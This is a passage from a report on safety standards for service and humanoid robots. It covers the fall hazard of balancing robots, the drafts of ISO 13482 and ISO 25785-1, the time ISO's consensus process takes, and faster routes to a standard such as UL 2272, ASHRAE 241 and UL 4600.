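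Wearable robots, which the first edition treated as physical assistants, have their own chapter. It covers injuries from the robot bending a joint too far, movements out of step with the wearer, and the dangers of putting the robot on and taking it off. The committee removed the clauses on person carriers without giving a reason in the foreword, and the draft contains no requirements for transporting people.

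The list of excluded machines grew from six entries to nine. The additions are cleaning robots and lawn mowers, driverless industrial trucks, and small self-driving cargo vehicles, which all have their own standards. Even specialists in standards can lose track of such lists. iTeh, which sells the draft, lists vacuuming robots and lawn mowers on its catalogue page as products the draft covers, although the draft excludes them.

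ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025 and still listed it at the same step in June 2026, although the final vote normally takes only eight weeks. A CEN record of the European version had given 22 March 2026 as the publication date, but it was not published by then. The 2014 edition remained in force.

ISO's public records give no reason for the delay, but the most likely cause is the European review. The committee prepared the draft at the European Commission's request, and consultants check such standards against the law before the Commission cites them. NSAI reports that 198 of the consultants' 243 assessments between March 2024 and March 2025 found non-compliance, which delayed the updates. The working group for ISO 10218 also had to meet to resolve a consultant's comments. But NSAI's figures do not show the result for ISO 13482, so it is still a guess that the review caused its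 delay.

### When a stopped robot falls over

A machine's safe state is the condition it enters when something goes wrong. For a robot arm bolted to the floor, this usually means the motors have no power and brakes hold the joints. A person who presses the emergency stop can expect the danger to end within moments.

An emergency stop, which protects people from a robot arm, can make a two-legged humanoid fall on them. A robot stands still without effort only while its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. Four wheels enclose a large area that hardly changes, but two feet enclose a small one. When a humanoid walks, its centre of mass keeps moving outside that area, and the robot has to put a foot down in time to catch itself. According to Prather and Keller, safety engineers must assume that a humanoid is unstable even with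 all its joints locked.

A rough calculation shows how serious this is. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. Suppose it tips over like a stiff, uniform rod of length L and mass m. Its centre of mass drops by L/2, and all the energy goes into rotation at angular speed ω:

mgL/2 = ½ (mL²/3) ω²

The top of the rod moves at ωL, so it reaches the floor at:

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 metres per second

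The fall releases about 530 joules. A robot that hits a person's chest with 280 newtons, the force ISO/TS 15066 permits, puts about 1.6 joules into the tissue. A real humanoid bends at the knees and hips, and a person under it would absorb only part of the energy. But the difference is more than 300 times, too large for such a fall to be acceptable under the contact limits for cobots.

Prather and Keller suggest classifying robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power.

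| Level | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power to all components at once |
| 1 | Uses brakes to take the energy out of its movement |
| 2 | Curls up to endanger a smaller area, whatever is around it |
| 3 | Observes its surroundings, then plans and makes a quick move to a safe state |
| 3-1 | Does the same even after losing its main power source |
| 4 | Moves at all times so that a failure or power loss will not endanger anyone nearby |

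The scale runs from simple to complex, but a higher level is not always more dependable. At level 3, the robot needs working cameras, planning software and motors just after something has gone wrong, and one of these may be what failed. Level 4 comes closest to inherently safe design. For example, the robot might always lean so that it would collapse away from people, but in a crowd there may be no clear direction to fall in.

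The movements that keep a robot from falling can also hurt people. Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards, but a humanoid may have to step quickly or throw out an arm to stay upright, and it could hit someone nearby. The committee has to decide when a robot may risk a small collision to avoid a large one.

### Measuring balance

If people's safety depends on a robot keeping its balance, the balance controller becomes part of the safety system. Prather and Keller consider the usual limits on failures per hour insufficient for balance, because a robot whose components all work can still fall if the floor is slippery or somebody bumps into it. They recommend the approach in ISO 21448, a standard that car engineers use for automated driving, which is to look for situations that the system cannot handle even when nothing has broken.

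For that, engineers need a way to measure how close a robot is to falling. Among the measures that Prather and Keller propose is the capture point, the place where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. If the centre of mass is at position x and height h and moves at speed v, a simple model of the robot as an upside-down pendulum gives:

capture point = x + v √(h/g)

For a centre of mass 0.815 metres above the floor, half the average height, the square root is 0.29 seconds. A push that sets the robot moving forward at half a metre per second shifts the capture point by about 14 centimetres. If the robot's toes are only 10 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass, leaning back will not stop it from falling and it has to take a step. The model assumes level ground and a constant height, and it does not account for whether a small child is standing where the foot has to land.

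Prather and Keller found no published standard test of balance for humanoids. They outline six tests: standing still under pushes and pulls, walking on uneven ground, carrying loads, handling objects, recovering from a fall, and physical contact with a person. In their plan, the IEEE and ASTM, an American standards organisation, would develop the measures and tests, and ISO would then set the minimum values for safety.

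The robot committee has itself nearly finished one set of tests, for evaluating how legged robots walk. The tests are in Part 5 of ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots*, whose final draft dates from February 2026. The draft does not specify which kinds of performance to test for a given robot. A buyer can use such tests to compare two robots, but they do not show whether either is safe enough to stand beside.

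### A standard for robots that balance

The proposal for ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for balancing robots, was open for comment in Britain until 12 April 2025. MTA, a trade association for manufacturing technology, reports in its notice that companies already use these robots at industrial sites and expect to use more. It says existing standards do not adequately cover this use, because the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply in industry.

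Prather and Keller found one standard that does not exclude legged robots, the American R15.08 for industrial mobile robots. It does not specify how a robot has to move, so a legged machine with arms can be within its scope. But the committee that wrote it had arms on wheeled bases in mind, and considered only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or held too far out. A humanoid maker could therefore follow every clause on stability without addressing the main reason its robot might fall.

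ISO set up Working Group 12 for the new standard. A comment period on a working draft closed on 21 June 2025, according to ISO's project record, *Robotics — Part 1*. The component maker Novanta, a member of the group, says development began in July and expects it to take three years (*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, 2026). A European adoption project followed in January 2026. By June the text had become a committee draft, and ISO had started a consultation on it.

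That schedule would put publication in mid-2028. Aaron Prather, who led the IEEE group, gave a similar estimate in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025), saying in September 2025 that humanoid standards would take another 18 to 36 months. Oitzman goes too far in concluding that companies cannot safely use humanoids around people before then. A company can carry out its own risk assessment under ISO 12100, though it will have no agreed test with which to convince a customer.

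ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Two-legged, four-legged and two-wheeled machines all qualify, with or without arms. This is a good definition because it is based on the hazard rather than the machine's appearance, so it can also cover designs that nobody has built yet. The committee did not try to define a humanoid, and the IEEE group gave up on doing so after finding every definition too narrow or too broad.

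The committee also limited the standard to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The standard leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, including by remote control, even though a remotely controlled humanoid falls over just as easily when the power fails. Part 1 covers only the robot, and the committee will write a separate Part 2 on building it into an application.

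Novanta reports that the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. This suits a technology that changes quickly. It also suits manufacturers, including Novanta's customers, because it leaves them more freedom. Whether it protects workers depends on the missing tests, because a requirement to fall safely means little without an agreed way to measure a safe fall.

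### Robots at home

For balancing robots outside industry, ISO 25785-1 refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. But its 2014 edition offers little help. It asks makers to minimise instability and refers to tests for wheelchairs, which do not change their base of support by taking steps. The 2024 draft has several clauses on instability during travel, under load and after a collision. But its clause on controlling stability is short, sharing one page with clauses on three other subjects.

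A falling robot may do the most harm in a home. Prather and Keller warn that a collapsing humanoid of more than 60 kilograms could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. Yet in their comparison of uses, they rate the risks of general home assistants as moderate. They name privacy, overreliance and cluttered rooms as the main risks and don't mention falling. The inconsistency may be because the group's chapters had different authors, but a committee that relied on the comparison alone could easily give home robots too low a priority.

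Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, has a broader objection to the new ISO 13482. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports his criticism that the standard covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different uses but does not set limits, propose tests or provide for enforcement. A standards committee cannot provide enforcement, because only governments and courts have that power. He is partly wrong about tests, because the 2024 draft has sections on verification and example methods for braking distance and for boarding lifts. His point about limits is stronger, because without agreed figures for contact with children or for a safe fall, each maker of a home robot sets its own.

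### Gaps and overlaps between scopes

Writing a new standard for each excluded group lets specialists concentrate on the hazards they know. But each new standard also adds boundaries between scopes, and a general-purpose robot can cross several of them in a day. The table shows how the drafts of ISO 13482 and ISO 25785-1 would apply to one model of humanoid in different jobs.

| Job | How the drafts treat it |
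|---|---|
| Carries boxes on its own in a closed warehouse | ISO 25785-1 applies |
| Does the same while an operator steers it remotely | ISO 25785-1 excludes it |
| Carries luggage through a hotel lobby | ISO 13482 applies |
| Crosses a street with a parcel | ISO 13482 has no requirements for taking part in road traffic |
| Carries a resident from bed to a chair | ISO 13482 has no requirements for transporting people |

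Transporting people has become a clear gap. ISO 13482:2014 covered it for person carriers, but the new edition drops it, and ISO 25785-1 excludes robots that people ride. Standards for other products may cover some of these machines. But Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to do tasks such as helping an elderly person out of bed, which they note goes beyond the present rules for collaborative robots.

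Scopes can also overlap. The draft of ISO 13482 applies to a robot with several intended uses if one of those uses is within its scope, so a maker that sells the same humanoid to warehouses and hotels will have to follow both standards. If the standards require different behaviour after an emergency stop, the usual rule of precedence does not determine which to follow, because both are type C.

The committee is trying to reduce such conflicts with ISO 25874, a planned type-B standard for both industrial and service robots. Comments on the first working draft closed in January 2026, and the working group started on a second in April. A common text could spare each group from writing its own clause on the same hazard. But the new standard's scope, as given in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, excludes industrial robots covered by ISO 10218 and service robots covered by ISO 13482. Read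 literally, that scope leaves out most of the robots for which the standard is meant to set common requirements. The committee may only mean that the existing standards take precedence for the robots they cover, in which case it should say so more clearly before publication. The draft also excludes transporting or lifting people, so it does not close that gap either.

Another project, ISO 26058-1, will cover industrial mobile robots but not balancing robots, which fall under ISO 25785-1, or industrial trucks, which have their own standard. If a company redesigned a four-wheeled warehouse robot to balance on two wheels, the robot would fall under a different standard, even if it did the same job at the same speed.

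Prather and Keller propose a shared classification of all robots by what they can physically do, how they behave and where people use them. Committees could then apply a requirement to every robot with a given property, such as falling over when it loses power. The definition in ISO 25785-1 already works this way. If the committee stopped limiting the standard to industrial sites, it could apply the same basic requirements on falling to homes and hotels, and add stricter ones where children or frail people are present. It would also have to set safety levels for untrained people who cannot get out of the way, the group for which it has the least data.

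## Where the years go in a consensus process

Working Group 12 expects its standard on balancing robots to take three years. The last revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight, although the group revising it had a complete draft of Part 1 in less than three. ISO's formal steps account for only a small part of such a delay, but they determine how long a committee can change a text and after what point a newly discovered hazard has to wait for the next edition.

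### From proposal to publication

A new ISO standard normally goes through six stages. The table follows the 2026 *Directives* from ISO/IEC, which took effect on 5 October 2026.

| Stage | Ballot or comment period | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour, and at least five (four in small committees) nominate experts |
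| Working draft | None fixed | The experts agree on a text |
| Committee draft | 8 weeks, or up to 16 | The chair finds consensus among the participating members |
| Public enquiry | 12 weeks | Two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative |
| Final draft | 6 weeks (8 under the old rules) | The same as for the enquiry |
| Publication | None | ISO corrects errors and publishes within 6 weeks |

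In the enquiry and the final vote, ISO ignores abstentions and any negative vote that comes without technical comments. The limit on negative votes can be the harder condition to meet. If 32 countries vote and all of them are participating members, 22 votes in favour satisfy the first condition, but nine against stop the draft, so it needs the support of three quarters. Countries outside the committee can vote too, and their support can offset some opposition within it.

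The enquiry is the last stage at which comments normally change the content. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, ISO publishes it directly. Otherwise the working group revises the text and ISO sends out a final draft, which countries can only accept or reject. ISO keeps any comments on an approved final draft for the next review. If researchers discover a new hazard during the final vote, the committee can't add a clause on it unless enough countries reject the whole document.

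### Deadlines and reviews

The previous rules (ISO/IEC, 2024) let a committee choose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months from approval of the project to publication, and extend it once by up to nine months. ISO (2026) announced the end of these tracks in a letter to its members. A project now has 36 months to reach the final-draft stage, and a full standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. ISO also cancels a project that has not reached the public enquiry by six months before its deadline.

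The comment period on a committee draft and the enquiry together take 20 of the 156 weeks before the deadline. The committee has the rest for writing, resolving comments and preparing each text for ISO. The 156 weeks exclude preliminary work, which can take up to 24 months, and any time laboratories spend comparing test results with each other. A committee can therefore do much of its thinking before the official start, which makes the project look faster without bringing protection any sooner.

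The old rules required a systematic review of each standard at least every five years after publication. In a 20-week ballot, ISO's members said whether they used the standard and whether the committee should confirm, change or withdraw it. Normally, a simple majority of the participating members that voted decided the outcome.

A five-year review could end without any change to the requirements. In 2005, the American committee had just completed the one that ANSI requires for R15.06. According to the Association for Advancing Automation, the committee decided to change nothing yet because the American standard was going to follow an ISO revision that was still several years away. The next American edition did not come out until 2013. For ISO 13482, the five-year limit passed in February 2019, but ISO did not mark the standard for revision until July 2021.

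ISO is replacing systematic reviews with stability dates, which apply from May 2027. A stability date is the end of the period in which the committee expects a document to stay unchanged. It can be at most five years away for a first edition, but each later confirmation can add up to 12 years. A committee can still start a revision at any time, but an inattentive one can leave a standard alone for more than twice as long as before. ISO has tightened the deadlines for projects, but the new system allows longer gaps between checks on whether a project is needed.

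### How long each hazard waited

The table compares the revision lag for four of the hazards in robot standards. Dates marked (j) depend on judgment, and the others are firm.

| Hazard | First public evidence | Project start | First interim text | First full requirement | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being trapped by a robot | July 1983 (j) | 1982 (j) | December 1984, NIOSH alert | June 1986, R15.06 (j) | About 3 years |
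| Intended contact with people | October 2009 (j) | 2010 (j) | February 2016, ISO/TS 15066 | February 2025, ISO 10218-2 | 6 years 4 months to the specification, 15 years 4 months to the standard |
| Deliberate attack | May 2017 (j) | June 2017 | December 2018, ISO guidance | February 2025, ISO 10218 | 7 years 9 months |
| Falling when the power is cut | April 2025 (j) | Mid-2025 | None | Mid-2028, forecast (j) | At least 3 years |

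The row on contact shows how much the timings depend on the choice of dates. The German insurers' guide of October 2009 is a better starting point than the first sale of cobots in 2008, because a product launch is not evidence of a hazard, and the guide set limits for contact that the standards did not contain. Work on the specification was under way by 2010, although the exact start is uncertain.

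A technical specification can contain requirements, so by the strict definition the lag ended in 2016, after six years and four months. The longer figure is the time contact limits took to enter the main standard. It exaggerates the danger to workers, because factories could use the specification in the meantime.

The interim text on attacks did less to close the gap because it was a technical report. Under ISO's rules, technical reports can't contain requirements or even formal recommendations, so a manufacturer could ignore the report and still conform to every robot standard.

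Trapping has the shortest lag, at three years, but also the least certain. That lag runs from the American magazine article that described four Japanese deaths to the first edition of R15.06, which required safeguards suited to the hazard. Specific clearance requirements for people programming a robot came only in 1999. If those count as the first adequate answer to trapping, the lag is 16 years.

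For falling, the count starts with the public proposal for a new standard, though engineers knew long before 2025 that a walking machine can fall over. Wrong autonomous decisions have no row because there is no clear event to count from. The first edition of ISO 13482, from February 2014, included a clause on them, so the committee may have acted before anyone was hurt.

These are a few hazards in one field, and most went through the same ISO committee, so they do not show how long ISO projects take on average or whether robot committees are slower than others.

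### The slowest steps

The dates of individual drafts show where the time went in two recent revisions. For the start dates, the table relies on DIN.

| Step | ISO 10218-1 | ISO 13482 |
|---|---|---|
| Project start to first public enquiry | June 2017 to February 2020, 32 months | November 2021 to August 2024, 33 months |
| First enquiry to final text | February 2020 to September 2022 at the latest, up to 31 months | August 2024 to July 2025, 11 months |
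| Final text to last vote | September 2022 or earlier to October 2024, at least 24 months | July 2025 to June 2026, 11 months without publication |
| Final vote and publication | October 2024 to February 2025, 4 months | Not complete by June 2026 |

In both projects, writing the first full draft took longer than any other single step. But about two thirds of the time spent on ISO 10218-1 came after that draft went out for comment. The first enquiry led to a second in June 2021. After the final text was written, at least two years passed before the vote that approved it.

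ISO may have held an earlier final vote. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2023), the first version of the final draft, lists a voting period from 24 November 2023 to 19 January 2024. NSAI, the Irish standards body, recorded no votes on the ISO 10218 series in 2023 and two on final drafts in 2024. The two votes in 2024 could both have been on Part 1, or there could have been one on each part.

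Even with two enquiries and two final votes, balloting under the 2024 rules would take about 36 weeks, or eight of the 92 months. ISO has now cut the final vote from eight weeks to six, but this makes almost no difference to a project of this length.

Both revisions also reached their first enquiry too late for the new rules, which allow 30 months without an extension. With an extension, ISO 13482 would have met its deadlines, but ISO 10218-1 would still have failed in mid-2021. It is hard to know how strictly ISO will apply these rules. Its catalogue entry for the published ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), gives a due date of 15 August 2022, more than five years after the start date that DIN reports, so ISO must have counted from a later date or allowed extra time.

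### What caused the delays

We can use the convenor's forecasts to divide the time spent on ISO 10218 roughly by cause. In October 2020, Nelson Shea (2020) said the group had planned to finish in summer 2021 but might now finish in summer 2022 because of COVID. The original plan allowed about four years, the pandemic added about one, and the remaining two and a half came after the revised target.

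European law best explains the last part of the delay. In September 2022, Nelson Shea reported in *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011* that the group had submitted its final drafts but that nobody had yet assigned a consultant to assess them against EU law, "due to issues in Europe". She warned that the assessment might still change the content. The delay therefore included both waiting and rewriting, though the public record does not show how much of each.

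ISO and CEN voted on the text in parallel, so factories in America and Japan had to wait for the European assessment too. ISO could have published earlier without waiting for the assessment, but Europe might then have ended up with a different text. The legal benefit in Europe came later still, when the Commission cited the standard in September 2026, about four years after the working group submitted its final drafts.

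Missing evidence caused most of the delay for contact limits before 2016. The Mainz pain study ran for three years and three months, more than half the time that ISO/TS 15066 took. A stricter deadline could not have produced those data sooner, only made the committee publish the insurers' estimates earlier. The committee ended up doing nearly that for the force limits.

The effect of disagreement is harder to measure, because a group can argue about one clause while it works on others. The dispute about a second control channel lasted for years. An ELE Times article by a writer from Analog Devices reports that more than 50 people came to some meetings and that the group had to limit how many each country could send. Having more people adds experience, but it also means more people have to agree on each contested sentence.

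Most experts also have other jobs, and meetings are infrequent. NSAI lists three working-group sessions abroad in 2024 and two online meetings, totalling about 21 working days. No Irish expert attended the first and longest session. The previous revision moved at a similar pace. Fryman counted 25 meetings of the ISO group by August 2010, after about nine years of work. If a question stays open at the end of a meeting, the group may not discuss it together again for several months.

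The follow-up report on using ISO 10218-2 shows the same pattern. ISO approved the project in October 2024 and opened the first working draft for comment in August 2025, more than nine months later. The comment period lasted less than four weeks.

Editing took little time by comparison. ISO's planning guide allows about 20 weeks to prepare, vote on and publish a final draft. Voting on the second version of the final draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2024) began on 7 October 2024, and the standard came out 17 weeks later. Aaron Prather, who led the IEEE study group on humanoids, said in Robotics 24/7's *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards* that standards bodies also need to address their bureaucracy. His criticism is fair for the European assessment but applies poorly to ISO's own ballots and editing.

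National adoption adds a final wait. ANSI dates the complete American edition, including the part for users, to 29 October 2025, almost nine months after ISO published its edition. The previous edition took longer. ISO published it in 2011, and the Robotic Industries Association's *New Robot Safety Standard Approved* (2013) announced the American version in May 2013.

### Robots that are already in use

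A new edition of a standard normally applies only to new machines. The Serbian standards body gives 5 February 2025 as the publication date of the new edition of ISO 10218-1 (ISS, 2025), so robots made before then do not have to meet it. Most workers therefore don't benefit until well after the revision is published.

Replacing older robots may add years to the wait. If factories keep robots for 12 years and buy the same number every year, half of the robots in use would meet the cybersecurity clause by February 2031 and all of them by February 2037, even if every new robot had met it from the day of publication. Those dates are almost 14 and almost 20 years after the public demonstration in May 2017.

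The real figures depend on how long robots last and how fast sales grow. Growing sales raise the share of new robots more quickly, but they don't help a worker whose employer keeps an old one. Owners can also choose to upgrade old robots, though they may need the maker's help to fix a weakness in the controller.

### What the delay buys

Some of the time spent reaching consensus improves the text. During the public enquiry, ISO expects its members to show the draft to the widest possible range of people in their country, whose comments form the basis of the national vote. Users, inspectors and small firms can then point out problems that the working group missed. For example, the second enquiry draft of ISO 10218-1 added cybersecurity to the instruction handbook, which is useful because the factory has to protect the network that the robot is connected to.

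A long negotiation can also make the result acceptable in more countries. When the Americans adopted the 2011 edition, the Robotic Industries Association said companies could now move a robot system between countries and still comply with safety rules. The association had an interest in praising its own standard, but the benefit is real. A maker with one set of requirements to meet can spend more on meeting them well, and a buyer can compare robots from different countries.

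Designers also need requirements that stay the same for a while. A robot controller takes years to develop, and a rule change halfway through can make finished work useless. Rule changes can do the same to testing equipment, as with the old springs in the devices that measure contact forces. ISO/IEC say the purpose of stability dates is to provide this predictability.

These benefits do not justify the whole delay, because much of it came from putting many changes in one document. According to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards* (2025), the revision of ISO 10218 combined clearer requirements for control systems, the specification on contact, guidance from two technical reports, new robot classes with their own tests, and cybersecurity. None of these could take effect until the whole text was ready and the European assessment was over.

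This arrangement delayed the cybersecurity clause most. Five years passed between the clause's first draft and its publication, and wider review can explain a few months of that. For most of that time, the short clause was nearly finished but was held back until several hundred pages on other subjects were ready.

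## Faster instruments inside standards bodies

The robot committee could have published its cybersecurity clause as an amendment to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 instead of keeping it for the full revision. Amendments are one of several instruments that let a standards body act before a new edition is ready. Some save time by skipping votes, and others by starting from a text that someone else has written.

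### ISO's shorter routes

The table follows the 2026 rules of ISO/IEC. The voting times are minimums and leave out the time needed to write the text.

| Instrument | What starts it | Who must agree | Shortest voting time | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The committee decides to change part of a standard | The same majorities as for a full standard | 12 weeks | At the next edition, which absorbs it |
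| Technical specification | The subject is still developing, or a draft standard has failed its vote | Two thirds of the participating members that vote | 16 weeks, or 8 after a failed draft | No fixed limit |
| Publicly available specification | An urgent market need | A simple majority of the participating members that vote | 8 weeks | After 6 years |
| International workshop agreement | ISO's technical management board accepts a proposal | The people at the workshop | No vote, but 90 days' notice | After 6 years |
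| Adoption (formerly fast-track) | Another organisation has already published a suitable document | Two thirds of the committee to begin, then the majorities for a public enquiry | 16 weeks | No fixed limit |

An amendment has the same force as the standard it changes, so it has to go through the same stages. It saves time because only the changes are open for comment, so nobody can delay a clause on passwords by reopening an argument about brakes. A committee can publish two amendments to a document, but a third change requires a new edition. Amending ISO 10218 would still have required the European legal assessment, but the consultant would have had a few pages to check instead of several hundred.

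Technical specifications such as ISO/TS 15066 skip the public enquiry, so countries outside the committee have no vote on them. ISO also allows competing specifications for the same problem, as long as none conflicts with an existing standard. This suits a subject on which experts still disagree, but buyers then have to choose between the specifications.

A publicly available specification (PAS) needs even less support. If all 33 participating members of the robot committee voted, 17 could approve a PAS, while a technical specification would need 22. The committee can write the PAS itself or adopt a document from outside. The German insurers' guide of 2009, with its provisional limits for contact, would have been a good one to adopt. Under today's rules, a PAS adopted in 2010 would have lapsed in 2016, the year ISO/TS 15066 came out. Factories outside Germany would have had usable figures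 about six years earlier.

Workshop agreements bypass the committees. Any organisation may register for the workshop without an appointment from its national standards body. If the chair judges that the participants agree, ISO publishes the text without further approval unless somebody appeals within eight weeks. The organisers must seek a balance of interests and may limit how many people one company sends. However, the proposer helps to choose the chair, participants may have to pay a fee, and the rules require only that participants come from more than one country. A workshop agreement is therefore weak evidence of what the world's experts think.

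Among the documents that standards bodies publish, only full European standards can give a manufacturer the presumption of conformity in the EU. These three kinds of document get their force from contracts and lawsuits instead.

The fast-track procedure could produce a full international standard. A chart in ISO/IEC's *Options for development of a project* (2012) shows that documents on this route skipped the working draft stage. In October 2026 ISO replaced the procedure with the adoption process, which it describes as a quicker route where suitable content already exists. The committee first votes for four weeks on whether to start, and all national bodies then vote for 12 weeks on the text. If their comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends, unless the original publisher agreed in advance that the document could go through the normal stages. National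 bodies can therefore accept or stop an outside text but have little chance to improve it.

### Emergency changes and continuous maintenance

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes the main American fire-safety codes, can make urgent changes to a code between editions by issuing a tentative interim amendment. According to a public notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NFPA normally revises each code every three to five years, and a revision takes about two years.

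The NFPA publishes the proposed amendment for public comment and sends it to the responsible committee. According to NFPA, three quarters of the committee's voting members must agree, on separate questions, that the change has technical merit and that it is an emergency. The association's Standards Council then decides whether to issue it. In one case, NFPA (2023) announced publication in the May/June issue of its newsletter and a comment deadline of 12 July, so the public had weeks to respond.

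An interim amendment can take effect within weeks of being issued. Health Facilities Management, a trade magazine for hospital engineers, reports that one to the Fire Code was issued on 15 April 2026 and took effect on 5 May. The amendment stays in the code until the next edition, when the committee has to consider the change again through the full process. The high majority and the second vote are sensible safeguards against using the procedure to avoid debate. But the magazine's list for that week in May also includes an amendment to a single paragraph on sprinkler pipes, which suggests that committees interpret "emergency" fairly broadly.

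Under continuous maintenance, an option in ANSI's rules for American standards, anyone may propose a change to any part of a standard at any time, without claiming an emergency. The committee must deal with each proposal on a published schedule. A change still needs consensus and has the same force as the rest of the standard. Proposals don't have to wait years for the next revision to begin, but experts still need time to agree, and the committee has to keep meeting.

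ISO has something similar for standards that it keeps as databases. National bodies and certain other organisations can request a change to one entry, and the committee normally has eight weeks to comment and six to vote. With the usual preparation time, a change takes about half a year. The database has no stability date, so the committee must review it continuously. A committee could keep a list of hazards in this form and add a newly discovered one without reopening the requirements for known hazards. But the procedure suits separate entries better than long, interdependent clauses, and a designer could not learn how to make the machine safe just from a new entry on a list.

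### Battery fires and UL 2272

Self-balancing scooters, usually called hoverboards, sold very well in the United States before Christmas 2015, and some caught fire. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) counted 52 fires reported by consumers between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016, with more than $2 million in property damage, according to UL (2017), the testing company formerly known as Underwriters Laboratories.

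In early February 2016, UL published UL 2272 as an "outline of investigation", a set of test requirements that UL can issue before a consensus committee has approved them. Standards for lithium-ion batteries already existed, but UL 2272 covers the scooter's whole electrical system (UL, 2016). This matters because a battery that passes its own tests can still overheat if the charger or the scooter's circuits do not manage it correctly.

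The government acted almost immediately. On 18 February Howell (2016), the CPSC's acting director of compliance, wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers, urging them to make sure that their scooters met UL 2272 and all the standards it refers to. *CPSC Tells Hoverboard Companies to Comply with UL Outline* (2016), in *Product Safety Letter*, reported that the agency would detain and seize noncompliant scooters at the border and seek recalls of those already sold. A text that one company had issued without a consensus vote thus helped decide which scooters could enter the country.

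Consensus came after UL had begun offering certification. In an August 2016 flyer, UL (2016) invited manufacturers to request a quote for certification but still listed agreement on the requirements among its future plans. By the end of the year, UL 2272 was a consensus standard in the United States and Canada. The committee also changed some requirements, and on 20 December Lee (2016), an engineer at the CPSC, asked UL to bring the changes into force as early as possible.

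The revision lag was thus two to three months for the first requirements and about a year for the consensus standard, compared with nearly eight years for deliberate attacks on robots.

The fast initial response did not remove unsafe scooters from use. Two years later, a CPSC letter (Kaye, 2018) described another fire that officials attributed to a hoverboard that did not meet the standard. In it, the agency warned that it might treat any scooter that failed to meet the standard as a substantial product hazard. The agency later sent a similar warning, which also covered electric bicycles, to more than 2,000 manufacturers and importers. Its consumer safety alert adds that even a compliant hoverboard may overheat or catch fire.

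### A ventilation standard in 116 days

ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, wrote Standard 241 on infectious aerosols at the request of the White House. According to slides from the Environmental Law Institute, the White House asked for a "national pathogen mitigation standard" on a "very aggressive schedule". The standard sets how much clean air building operators need to provide per person when the risk of infection is high. The air can come from outdoors or through filters.

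| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2022 | ASHRAE's board approves the project |
| 28 February 2023 | The committee begins to meet |
| 15 May 2023 | ASHRAE announces a complete first draft |
| 24 June 2023 | ASHRAE approves the standard |
| 7 July 2023 | ASHRAE publishes it |

The dates for the draft, approval and publication come from ASHRAE's own announcements. The committee wrote a draft in 76 days, and approval followed 40 days later, less than half the 12 weeks that ISO allows for a public enquiry alone. *ASHRAE Approves Groundbreaking Airborne Infection Risk Mitigation Standard*, a notice from ASPE, the society of plumbing engineers, confirms that there was a public review but says the result is not an ANSI standard. The committee therefore did not need ANSI's approval, which depends on evidence that a developer has followed the rules on openness, balance and the handling of objections.

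The response was slower than it looks when counted from the start of the project. The Environmental Law Institute's slides cite an April 2020 preprint by Li and colleagues, which found that the coronavirus had probably spread through the air of a poorly ventilated restaurant. The revision came more than three years later. ASHRAE's task force had issued guidance in the meantime, but nobody had turned it into requirements that a city could write into its building code.

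ASHRAE also had to set an amount of clean air while the evidence was incomplete. *Control of Infectious Aerosols* (ASHRAE, 2023) states in its scope that the standard may not substantially reduce transmission in all situations, because infectious agents and people's susceptibility vary. Giving operators a figure with this caveat is better than giving them none.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 2272 and Standard 241 specify what to build or install. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, instead requires a safety case from the developer. UL's standards organisation defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment (*Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

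Suppose a company wants to run driverless delivery vans in a city at night. Its safety case might claim that the vans will stop for pedestrians in the dark. The company would have to support the claim with test results and argue that the tests resemble the streets where the vans will drive. An assessor can then challenge each part separately. For example, the tests may be sound but leave out people in dark clothing or children stepping out from between parked cars.

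UL 4600 helps with this by giving developers long lists of prompts covering hazards, faults and situations they might overlook, including foreseeable misuse and physical attacks such as damaging a sensor. According to the scope reproduced by GlobalSpec, the lists are not exhaustive, and design teams should add items that matter for their own vehicle. Meeting the requirements is necessary but may not be enough for an acceptable safety case. A developer therefore cannot justify omitting an obvious hazard because the standard does not list it.

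The standard also requires developers to use data from vehicles on the road. They choose measurements that could show a claim in the safety case is wrong. If the case assumes that the van fails to detect a pedestrian no more than once in a million encounters, and the rate on the road is higher, the company has to correct the van or the argument. The company can therefore respond to a newly discovered hazard without waiting for a committee to add a clause.

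UL announced the first edition of UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. The second edition followed in March 2022 and changed the sections on safety cases, hazards, assessment and sensors. The third followed in March 2023. By comparison, almost 14 years passed between the last two editions of ISO 10218. According to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, anyone interested can ask to take part in revisions, but only members of the technical panel vote.

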